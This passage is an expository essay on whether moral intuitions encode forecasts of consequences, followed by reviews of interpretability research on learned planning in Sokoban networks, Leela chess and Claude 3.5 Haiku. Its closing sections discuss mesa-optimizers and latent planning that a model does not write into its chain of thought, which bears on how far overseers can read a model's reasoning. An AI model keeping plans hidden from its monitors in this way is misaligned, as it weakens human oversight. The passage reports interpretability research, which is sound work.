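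According to Greene's dual-process theory, a controlled process favours saving more lives in both cases, but only the push triggers an automatic emotional reaction against hurting someone at close quarters. Cushman (2013) reviews the evidence for this. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which seems to help bring emotion into decisions, are more willing to approve of acts like pushing, while people given a drug that raises serotonin are less willing. Doing a second mental task slows judgements in favour of saving more lives, but only in cases that resemble the push.

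If Greene were right, concern for consequences would be mostly deliberate, and the intuition against pushing would come from something else. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested the first claim in *The intuitive greater good* (2019). People answered each dilemma under time pressure while holding other information in memory, then answered it again with no time limit. When their final answer favoured saving the greater number, their first answer had already done so in more than 70 per cent of cases. In those cases, people seem not to have needed deliberation to overcome an initial objection, though even a hurried answer requires some thought about what the dilemma says.

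Other experiments also give Greene's prediction little support. Across dozens of published attempts to hurry, distract or tire people, the average effect on their verdicts was in the direction he predicted but not statistically significant. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene conceded that these dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one. He maintained that studies of brain damage still point to two distinct processes, one emotional and one rational, but accepted that the theory needs revision.

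We can't tell from how quickly someone reaches a moral verdict whether it is about outcomes or whether it is right. In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, De Neys (2020) criticises the assumption that deliberate thinking gives the correct answer by definition.

Approving of the push also need not reflect concern for the five, since someone might approve because she doesn't much mind pushing people. Bertram Gawronski and Jennifer Beer argued in 2017 that a verdict counts as sensitive to consequences only if it changes when the consequences do. Outcome devaluation relies on the same reasoning. If she would also approve of pushing the man to save a parked car, the five workers had little to do with her verdict. When Gawronski and other colleagues varied the consequences, giving people a second mental task made them more inclined to do nothing but didn't noticeably reduce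 their sensitivity to consequences.

### An aversion to the act itself

Fiery Cushman, who worked with Greene on some of this research, thinks the contrast between emotion and reason is the wrong one. Someone who favours saving five people must care about them, as well as know that five is more than one. Someone who objects to pushing a person but not to flipping a switch must process information about the act. Cushman proposes instead that one process attaches value to actions and the other to their expected outcomes. He identifies the first with model-free learning and the second with model-based learning.

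Most people have seen pushing lead to tears or punishment. A model-free learner would therefore store a low value for pushing people, and would use that value on the footbridge without considering the five workers. Flipping a switch has no such history. On this account, the feeling that pushing is wrong comes from past consequences and contains no prediction about this push, so it would be closer to a concealed memory of consequences than a concealed judgement about them.

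In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) tested whether people are still averse to an act when they know it is harmless. They recruited 108 people for three conditions. Some carried out five pretend attacks on a research assistant or a doll, including hitting a false shin with a hammer, firing a disabled handgun into the assistant's face and smacking a lifelike baby doll against a table. Others watched someone else do these things. The rest performed similar but innocent actions, such as hammering an imaginary nail. The experimenter stressed that nobody would be hurt.

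The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels narrow and tends to increase during unpleasant stress. While people thought about what was coming, it rose by an average of 75 units in those about to attack, 34 in those about to watch and 29 in those about to do something innocent. Afterwards it was still up by 47 units in the attackers and 10 in the watchers, but had fallen by 28 in the third group.

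This resembles a devaluation test, except that the experimenters removed a bad outcome instead of spoiling a good one. The aversion remained. People may have imagined the harm even though they knew it wouldn't happen, but those who watched could have imagined it just as easily.

The results warrant some caution because equipment failures and other measurement problems removed 33 people from the physiological analysis, and the difference between attacking and watching was only just significant. Watchers also reported feeling as bad as attackers did. The attackers may have expected consequences other than injury, such as embarrassment. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment exactly. *Emotional and Cognitive Responses to Theatrical Representations of Aggressive Behavior* reports that acting out aggression affected people more than watching it, but its sample was small and it relied mainly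 on self-reports.

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) used questionnaires to separate aversion to harmful kinds of action from aversion to bad outcomes. They asked people how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, which hurts nobody, or about seeing a footballer break his leg, which they did not cause. According to Cushman's review, people who were more upset by the harmless acts were much more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when the questionnaires were two years apart. Aversion to the bad outcomes predicted these verdicts weakly or not at all.

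Ayars (2016) objects that people learn to dislike many acts without thinking them immoral. Someone who has burnt her hand on a stove avoids touching it, but she doesn't condemn people who touch it. Moral judgement must therefore involve more than a stored negative value. Ayars also points out that there is little evidence for one of the theory's central predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgements.

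### Killing as a means

Some moral intuitions depend on how an outcome comes about. In one scenario, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar, and the man's body slows it and saves five people. In another, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar away from five people but also drops a man onto the side track, where the boxcar hits him. Evan uses the man's death as a means, while for Dennis it is a side effect. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, had 332 people rate pairs of scenarios like these on a seven-point scale. People judged harm as a means more harshly in all six pairs that tested the distinction, though in five of them the average difference was half a point or less.

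The researchers then asked people to explain their ratings. When a pair contrasted harmful acts with harmful omissions, 81 per cent of the explanations named a difference that could account for the ratings. The figure was 60 per cent for harm with and without physical contact, but only 32 per cent for harm as a means and harm as a side effect. In that last group, some people denied any moral difference between cases they had just rated differently.

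To treat Evan and Dennis differently, people have to register a causal fact, which is whether the man's body stops the boxcar. Their intuition therefore seems to draw on something like a world model, even if they can't state the distinction. The scenarios used phrases such as "in order to" and "as a side effect", so people may have responded partly to the wording. One person dies and five survive in both cases, so the intuition can't be a judgement only about how good the outcome is.

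Cushman explains the difference by extending model-free learning to goals. Evan has to adopt the goal of getting a man hit by a boxcar. Adopting goals like "harm a person" has usually turned out badly, so such goals have acquired a low value. Dennis only has to adopt the goal of diverting a boxcar. Ayars replies that this explanation needs unsupported assumptions.

Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, explains moral intuitions through planning that stops too soon. On her account, three systems contribute to decisions: a model-based system, a model-free system, and a Pavlovian system of reflexes that approach good things and withdraw from bad ones. These reflexes can interrupt planning when it reaches an unpleasant outcome, so the outcomes that would follow it count for less.

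Suppose that saving five people is worth 5, killing one is worth −1, and an interruption halves the weight of everything on its branch. For Dennis, the death and the rescue are on separate branches and only the death loses half its weight, so pulling the lever is worth 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5. For Evan, the rescue comes through the death, so both lose half their weight and pulling the lever is worth 0.5 × (−1 + 5) = 2. Without the interruption, pulling either lever would be worth 4.

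The intuition against using someone as a means is a concealed judgement about consequences, distorted by a reflex that interrupts forecasts, if Crockett is right, and a stored value if Cushman is right. The ratings fit both explanations. Researchers could test between them by giving people long experience of a game in which adopting a harmful-looking goal always turns out well. A stored value should gradually improve, while the reflex should be harder to change.

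### Can feelings be well trained?

Railton thinks psychologists underestimate moral feelings when they treat them as fixed, automatic responses. He cites neuroscience research that describes the affective system, which produces feelings, as a flexible learning system. A moral feeling could then be a learned, unspoken estimate of what will happen, like the unease that made the fire officer order his crew out before the floor collapsed.

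Greene (2017) replies that an intuition is only as good as the experience and training behind it. Pushing someone in front of a vehicle almost never saves lives, so a feeling learned from ordinary life will misjudge a case where it does. What we experience as duty may simply reflect the limits of this kind of learning. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* adds that even if sophisticated learning produces our intuitions, philosophers who rely on them still need to give a reason to trust them. Both replies question the reliability of intuitions, which is compatible with intuitions being forecasts of consequences.

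A more direct way to test whether moral attitudes follow consequences is to change the consequences. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) did this in four experiments with 2,328 people, reported in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*. In 13 realistic dilemmas, each person chose between following a moral rule and breaking it for an apparently better result, and read what happened after each choice. Cost–benefit reasoning always turned out well in one group, and following the rule always did in the other.

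In the first experiment, the share of people choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52 to 68 per cent in the group where that option worked and fell from 56 to 44 per cent in the group where it didn't. What people learned also affected their answers about whether it is acceptable to harm some people to help others. In the fourth experiment, it affected donations in a seemingly unrelated study about two hours later, among people whose earlier choices suggested they had learned about general ways of making decisions.

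People's trust in moral rules therefore depends partly on how well the rules seem to work. But when people imagined harmless versions of harmful acts, such as shooting someone with a prop gun, the two groups reacted about equally. Thirteen choices may be too few to change a feeling built up over a lifetime. Still, the result suggests that people can change how they decide without changing how they feel about particular acts.

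### Are moral rules stored reasoning?

A more ambitious view treats moral rules, traditions and instincts as stored results of reasoning about consequences. It goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent that cares only about outcomes can't work out the consequences of every possible act at every moment. It would be too slow.
2. In a stable environment, acts of the same kind tend to have similar consequences. Stealing openly, for instance, usually ends badly.
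3. The agent can therefore label kinds of acts as good or bad and follow the labels, working out consequences only in unfamiliar cases or to check that a label still holds.
4. Human moral rules look like these labels. When people reflect on a rule that no longer leads to good outcomes, they drop it.
5. So people value honesty and loyalty only as means to good outcomes, and are consequentialists through and through.

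The first three steps are plausible, and they explain why an agent that cares only about outcomes might feel strongly about acts. But they don't show that anyone who feels strongly about acts cares only about outcomes, so the argument depends on the fourth step. Parents can teach a rule without explaining it, and evolution can produce an aversion without any reasoning.

People often defend their rules by pointing to consequences, but this is weak evidence that their intuitions are judgements about consequences, since Haidt's interviewees also looked for harm after they had condemned Julie and Mark. People also sometimes keep a rule when it leads to a worse outcome. Most, for example, still refuse to push the man off the footbridge. A defender of the view could say that they expect hidden harms, such as a general loss of trust. That may be true of some people, but if any refusal can count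 as a prediction of some unnamed harm, the view no longer rules anything out. The same problem arises if "a world in which I have not killed anyone" counts as one of the outcomes.

To test this view, we need a rule that no longer has any benefit. Suppose a village forbids washing in the stream above its well because this once made people ill, and then closes the well and installs piped water. If the villagers start washing in the stream the next day, they had obeyed the rule because they expected washing there to cause illness. If they feel uneasy for a few months and then relax, they had probably stored a negative value for washing there, which experience then corrected. But suppose their grandchildren know why the rule existed and that the reason has gone, and still call washing there wrong. If they walk an extra mile to avoid it even when nobody would see them, and expect no benefit from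 doing so, they value keeping the rule for its own sake.

Aversion to incest is a real case close to this. Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel studied adults who had grown up in communal children's groups on Israeli kibbutzim. In 2012 they reported that people who had lived with their peers for longer felt more sexual aversion towards them and judged sex between such peers more wrong. The peers weren't related, so inbreeding wasn't a danger. The likely explanation is that growing up with someone was a good sign of kinship for our ancestors, and the aversion still responds to it.

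On the historical view, this aversion is for the sake of avoiding inbreeding, because that benefit explains why people have it. But there is no sign that the people who feel it have predicted anything, or that anyone else reasoned it out for them. The aversion therefore counts against the claim that all moral feelings are stored reasoning. Some rules probably are, especially those that people adopted after seeing what happened without them.

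### What makes an act right

Moral philosophers also distinguish between producing good consequences and thinking about consequences. Critics of utilitarianism had long complained that nobody has time to calculate the effects of every act. In 1971, R. Eugene Bales replied that they were confusing an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. An ethical consequentialist can hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences and still advise people to decide in some other way. The jurist John Austin had made a similar point in 1832, when he denied that any sound utilitarian thought a lover should kiss his mistress "with an eye to the common weal".

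R. M. Hare developed the idea into a theory of two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to select those principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare thought people should think at the intuitive level most of the time, because they are short of time and information and are good at deceiving themselves in their own favour.

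Railton took a similar position in 1984, well before his article on intuition. His "sophisticated consequentialist" might be a husband who looks after his wife out of love, without asking whether this does the most good. But he would change how he lives if he came to think it morally indefensible. His concern for consequences shapes his way of life but needn't enter into each choice.

This husband resembles the agent in the stored-reasoning argument, but Railton is describing a way someone could live and doesn't claim that everyone lives like this. Ethical consequentialism doesn't require anyone to. By its standard, a man can do the right thing without ever having thought about consequences, and thinking about them constantly doesn't guarantee that he will.

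Maier and colleagues illustrate this with the play *Terror*, in which a fighter pilot shoots down a hijacked airliner with 164 people on board to protect 70,000 in a stadium. He weighed the consequences, but if the passengers were about to overpower the hijacker, he didn't make the choice with the best consequences. The woman who found her sister's diary may have made the best choice without weighing the consequences. If reading it would have hurt her sister and done no good, an ethical consequentialist can say she was right to leave it alone. To learn whether she left it alone for that reason, we would still have to see what she does when her sister can no longer be hurt.

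## Can a network trained without a planner learn to plan?

Researchers can record every number an artificial neural network computes while it makes a choice, change some of those numbers, and run the same choice again. We can't do the same with the woman who left the diary alone, to see whether she expected her sister to be hurt and whether she would choose differently without that expectation. This kind of experiment, in which researchers alter a planned route and check whether the behaviour changes to match, would settle the doubt about Pfeiffer and Foster's rats.

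Networks that nobody built to plan are the most informative. An ordinary chess engine looks ahead because programmers wrote a search for it, whereas the Pong program learned only from rewards. If a network trained that way turns out to forecast, a system can meet the internal requirement without anyone having programmed it to forecast.

### A game with no way back

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The levels in these studies usually have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 by 8 squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. Unless that corner is a target, the player can no longer solve the level, although the game continues.

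A learner gets little warning of such mistakes. In a typical set-up, it earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, earns 10 for finishing and loses 0.1 for every step. Pushing a box into a corner that makes the level unsolvable loses only 0.1, the same as a harmless step. The points can also reward a bad move, because pushing a box onto the nearest target earns 1 at once but may block the way to another target. A learner could pick up a rule against corners without forecasting anything, but other traps depend on the layout of the whole level, and the test levels are new to it.

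In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether ordinary model-free training could produce planning in a network with enough capacity for it. They designed the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which stores stacks of number grids that line up with the board. The numbers for each square depend mainly on the earlier numbers for that square and its neighbours. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers, runs through them three times before each move (each run is called a tick), and carries its numbers over to the next move. The designers didn't include a search procedure or a component for predicting the next position.

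The network behaved as though it could plan. It rivalled MuZero, which has a built-in planner, and it coped with different numbers of boxes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving it more time, by showing it the opening position ten times before it moved, raised its solve rate by 4.7 per cent. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the benefit of extra time appears within the first 70 million steps of training.

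None of this showed what was happening inside the network. Extra time might help even a network that doesn't plan, since information in a DRC mostly spreads from each square to its neighbours and may need several ticks to cross the board. A network could play better after a pause simply because information about a distant wall had time to affect its next move.

### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for saying that a network plans:

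1. It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates the plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

These requirements are close to Yudkowsky's, and the last one excludes cases like the baggage handler, whose forecast has nothing to do with his drive. The network has to predict consequences somehow, but it doesn't need a separate world model.

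To look for plans in a DRC network, Bush and colleagues chose two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. These facts depend on what the network goes on to do, so the researchers could label the positions in a game only after it had finished.

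They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read specific information from a network's internal activity. Each probe took the 32 numbers that one layer stored for a square and computed a weighted sum of them for each of the five values, so it had only 160 weights. A classifier that small is unlikely to solve a level by itself. The researchers also trained similar probes on the board alone, and these did far worse. The network's activity therefore contained information about its later moves that a simple probe couldn't work out from the position.

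Successful probes don't show that the network uses this information. People in Konovalov and Krajbich's mouse-tracking study seemed to know things that didn't affect their choices. But when Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, the network first formed a short route, which was blocked, and then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target it was going to push a box to.

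These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they can't show how often. To measure the process, Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions became more accurate over those ticks, which shows that the network was settling on what it would later do. The researchers take this to mean that the plans were improving, but the network could also settle on a bad plan.

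A comparison across training makes their interpretation more plausible. They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps. The copies whose future moves the probes could read well also tended to solve more levels after a pause. This links the benefit of extra time, which had been ambiguous, to the plans.

### Changing the plan

The third condition, that plans influence behaviour, requires a causal intervention, which means changing the network's internal activity and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues used the probes for this as well. Each probe has a list of 32 weights for each of its five values, such as "never". If *g* is the list of numbers the network stores for a square and *w* is the list of weights for "never", the intervention is:

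g ← g + w

This makes the network represent the square more as one that, for instance, no box will ever leave.

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network would normally take the short one. In some levels these were routes for the player to reach the area with the boxes, and in others they were routes for a box to reach its target. The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route and a direction at the start of the long one, then counted how often the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random lists of numbers of similar overall size.

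| Layer changed | Player took the long route | With random numbers | Box took the long route | With random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each type came from only 25 designs, each used in eight orientations. The results also varied a lot between sets of random numbers, especially in the levels about the player's path, so an arbitrary disturbance can sometimes make the network take the long way. The contrast for boxes in layer 3 is the most convincing.

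The researchers added a direction only at the start of the long route. In the examples they show, the probes then found the rest of that route in the network's activity, and the network followed it. This is hard to explain unless the stored route helps to guide the moves, so "never" probably did not just act as a barrier that the network walked around.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues studied another DRC network, trained for two billion steps, and found that they could read its plans without probes. They inspected all 96 of the network's channels, which are grids of numbers, and found 59 *path channels* that together store the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the network will push a box right from that square. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves about ten to fifty ahead. This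 lets the network store a plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down across the same square later.

To test whether the network needed these stored plans, the researchers erased what a channel had carried over from the previous move and let the network recompute it from the current position. Erasing the 59 path channels in this way cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The larger size of the first group does not fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

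Taufeeque and colleagues also compared path channels with probes as ways of controlling the network. Changing the channels for the player's movements made the network take a different action chosen by the researchers 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for probes. For box movements the gap was small, with 86.3 per cent for channels and 82.5 per cent for probes. They think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore be good at predicting a network's actions without identifying what causes them.

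The connections between channels show how the network builds a route. Suppose p(x) is the number in a "box right" channel for square x, and x increases to the right. A much simplified version of what happens at each update is:

p(x) ← p(x) + a × p(x − 1) + b × p(x + 1)

The term with *a* extends a route forwards. If the network is going to push a box right from square x − 1, the box will arrive at x, where the network may push it right again. The term with *b* extends a route backwards from a target. Together they capture that pushing a box right moves it one square right. This is part of a world model, though nobody trained the network to predict positions.

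Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, and the same connections spread these along the route. For example, p might be 1 on the last square before a wall and −3 on the wall. If b is 0.3, the wall reduces p on that last square to 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = 0.1, and the route starts to disappear. When two routes for a box compete, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a larger, 20-by-20 level. The network first extended one route forwards from a box and another backwards from the target. At a fork, the backward route went straight on instead of turning, because the connections for straight lines are stronger than those for turns. It then met a wall, turned and ran into a dead end. Negative numbers from the wall at the dead end spread back along the route and weakened it as far as the fork. The turn at the fork then became active,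 and the new route joined the one from the box.

When the researchers forced the numbers near the dead end to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. This is good evidence that the negative numbers normally make the network abandon a blocked route. The researchers repeated the test on cases from 512 levels where a planned step had suddenly weakened next to a negative number. Removing the negative number kept the step from weakening 85.1 per cent of the time in channels that store distant moves, but only 48.9 per cent of the time in channels that store imminent moves, probably because negative numbers there also have other uses.

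The researchers also used what they had learned to repair a failure. The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards, counting the outer walls, and it couldn't solve a 40 by 40 version of the same level because its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the strength of the connections that maintain the routes by 1.2, the routes stopped fading and the network solved the level. This small change would probably not have worked if they had misunderstood how the network builds its plans.

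This process meets the second of Bush's conditions, but the evaluation is crude. The network usually prefers short routes, as expected, since training penalised it for every step. But Taufeeque and colleagues found nothing in the path channels that measures a route's length. Short routes usually win because they reach the target sooner and then suppress the alternatives. In one test, the researchers gave the network two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, that each needed two more squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one.

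The preference for short routes is therefore like the early queen moves of Dennett's chess program, in that the network doesn't store it as an aim, but the routes themselves can be read from the network's channels. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the network a real example of a *mesa-optimizer*, a term from 2019 for a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. The network does search for a way to reach an outcome, but it seems to rank routes mainly by whether they reach it, and to take the first that does.

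The explanation is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the network decides to leave one box and work on another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the network's plan for no apparent reason. But they found similar path channels and connections in four other separately trained networks of the same design, so the method isn't unique to one training run.

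### Looking ahead at chess

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network computes a probability for every legal move from one position in a single pass, and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Unlike the Sokoban networks, it learned with a planner, because its training examples came from searches by an earlier version of Leela. It might have reduced the results of those searches to patterns it can recognise, much as a person's habits can store the results of earlier planning.

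In one of the puzzles the researchers used, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A player who doesn't foresee the rook move would see only the loss of a knight. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. Their results therefore cover only hard positions that Leela gets right.

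The researchers first made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced its activity on one square in one layer at a time with its activity from the changed puzzle. If this made Leela less likely to find the right move, the activity they replaced must have mattered.

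In the example, the follow-up move will land on h4. Copying in the layer 10 activity for the corresponding square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The square where the researchers had made the change and the square where the first move would land also mattered, for obvious reasons. Of the remaining squares, copying in the activity for even the most important one in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50 per cent to about 37.

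Jenner and colleagues also found one way that information about the follow-up move reaches the square of the first move. Networks of this type have *attention weights*, which control how much information one square takes from another. In one component, a single weight often carries information from the follow-up move's square to the first move's square. When they set this weight to zero, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights in that component to zero had a much smaller effect.

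Finally, a probe could identify the follow-up move's destination 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe succeeded only 15 per cent of the time on a network with random connections.

This was the first evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's network, but Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares lines. Planning doesn't always require such comparison. The fire officer who settled on the ladder belt imagined one option at a time and rejected options when he foresaw trouble. To plan as he did, Leela would have to turn to another move when the line it was following went wrong.

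*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines look-ahead over more moves and along more than one line of play. Some of the puzzles ran to seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent. Probes could still predict where the seventh move would land better than probes of a random network could, but their accuracy was low. Cruz thinks seven moves is close to the network's limit.

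Another 609 puzzles had two good first moves, and Leela was almost equally likely to choose either. When Cruz disturbed Leela's activity for a later move in one line, Leela often became more likely to choose the other line's first move. A player who compares lines would react the same way after finding a flaw in one.

Cruz doesn't claim to have shown that this is true planning rather than sophisticated pattern matching. The component Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's follow-up lands on a different square, especially if it gives checkmate. Leela may therefore recognise a familiar type of combination as a whole, including where its later moves land.

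A network that relies on stored forecasts would resemble a rat with a successor representation. It may still meet the internal requirement, because it would choose its first move partly on the basis of what it represents as coming later. But relying on stored forecasts would not count as planning for anyone who thinks planning has to involve building new sequences. The evidence for building new sequences is much better in the Sokoban networks, where researchers can watch a route grow.

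### Solutions that the network finds and drops

A network can also contain a forecast that doesn't determine its final move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer, but Leela's final choice was a different move. Using criteria like Jenner's, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 that Leela solved, so the fault is far from rare.

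A middle layer might find the right move by luck, or because it is biased towards checks and captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the follow-up move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the move up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. Leela also has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move Leela chose.

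The correct move usually began a line that gave up material, and Leela usually replaced it with a quiet move. This suggested that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. To test this, the researchers altered activity in a late layer of the network so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

That figure probably overstates how many solutions Leela had already found but not played. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let Leela solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions tend to be bold moves, so a bolder Leela will solve more puzzles whether or not it had already found the answer. On the general set, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. But changes in random directions helped much less, which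 supports the idea that caution was a large part of the problem.

Leela wasn't trained to make these mistakes. Its network was trained to match the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the search chose the correct move 99.4 per cent of the time. These positions probably didn't appear in the network's training. Cautious play works well in most games, and the network seems to have carried it over to positions where caution was a mistake.

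A cautious club player might do the same. She sees that giving up her queen leads to mate, feels uneasy about losing the queen, and plays a safe move instead. She did look ahead, but what she saw wasn't the reason for her move, so the move doesn't meet the internal requirement.

Leela's forecast can influence its choice of move to varying degrees. In one forgotten puzzle, the network gave the correct move a probability of 5.8 per cent. When the researchers removed the single attention weight that carries information back from the follow-up move, the probability fell to 1.0 per cent. Look-ahead was therefore still raising the probability of the correct move, but not enough for Leela to choose it.

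Finding a planner inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do. Anyone who assumed that Leela's look-ahead decides the move would be wrong about every forgotten puzzle. Leela's mistakes also don't show that it can't find a mate in two, because it often can in the puzzles it gets wrong.

### How far these results reach

The evidence is strongest for DRC networks playing Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban network with a different design and in a DRC network playing a simple version of Pac-Man. They still consider it an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela, but tested the causes in only one.

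Both games are also unusually well suited to planning, because the whole position is visible and the rules never change. The DRC and Leela both keep separate numbers for each square of the board, which gives them an obvious place to represent a plan. Networks that write text or explore a partly visible world have no such board. Some researchers have started to study the networks that explore, and *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) cites work on implicit planning by model-free agents in open-ended environments.

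The Sokoban networks aren't general-purpose planners either. They can find new routes in levels they have never seen, but only to push boxes onto targets. A rat that no longer wants sucrose can stop pressing the lever that delivers it, whereas the DRC has no input for what a target is worth and would presumably keep pushing boxes onto worthless targets.

The network's knowledge of the rules is just as fixed. In a version of Sokoban that let the player pull boxes as well as push them, a corner would no longer be a trap. A person would understand this as soon as they heard the new rule. The network learned what pushing does by adjusting its connections over millions of steps, and it would probably keep avoiding pushing boxes into corners until a lot more training had changed those connections.

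## Do language models plan without writing the plan down?

A Sokoban network can stand still while it works out a route, but a language model adds to the text every time it runs and normally can't remove what it has added.

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A simple program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most of the training consists of predicting the next token in text that people wrote. The training procedure includes no instruction to plan, although the people who wrote the text often planned what they wrote.

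A model could plan in its *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. It could also plan in its activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token, without writing the plan down. This second kind, called *latent planning*, could meet the internal requirement but not the verbal one.

A model's number of layers limits its latent planning. At each token's position, a layer can use only the results of lower layers at that position and, through attention, at earlier ones. A model with L layers can therefore carry out a chain of at most L layers before it produces the next token, however long the text is. Each token it writes is fed back into the first layer, so writing T tokens allows a chain of up to T × L layers. For a model with 96 layers, that is 96 layers for a single token and 9,600 for a hundred tokens of reasoning.

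### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from poetry. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as it completed a couplet. In the first line, a man saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and the model added, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

The model might have written whatever made sense and chosen a rhyming word only at the end of the line, which is what the researchers expected. Or it might have picked "rabbit" first and written towards it.

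To find out, the researchers used a more readable imitation of the model's internal components. This imitation breaks the activity down into *features*, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit" or a rhyming sound. They traced which features had contributed to a word, then checked the result by changing those features in the real model.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they suppressed both features and added one for "green", the line could end in "green". Making this change at any other position had no effect.

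The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the model followed the injected word instead of the rhyme, but the line leading to it still made sense.

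This is the same kind of evidence as a Sokoban network taking the long route after its plan was changed, but it has gaps. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some plans. Their tools gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. They also didn't show that the model compares the line it could write for "rabbit" with the line it could write for "habit". Both words were active at once, but the model may simply have used the more active one, much as the Sokoban network takes the stronger of two routes.

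### Why "an" comes before "accountant"

A cheaper way to look for plans is to train a probe to read a future word from a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this isn't enough. Suppose a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the numbers several steps ahead, but the model doesn't need to plan to continue the series. They set two conditions instead:

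1. *Forward planning*: the model has an internal representation of a later word or concept, and this causes the model to write it.
2. *Backward planning*: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

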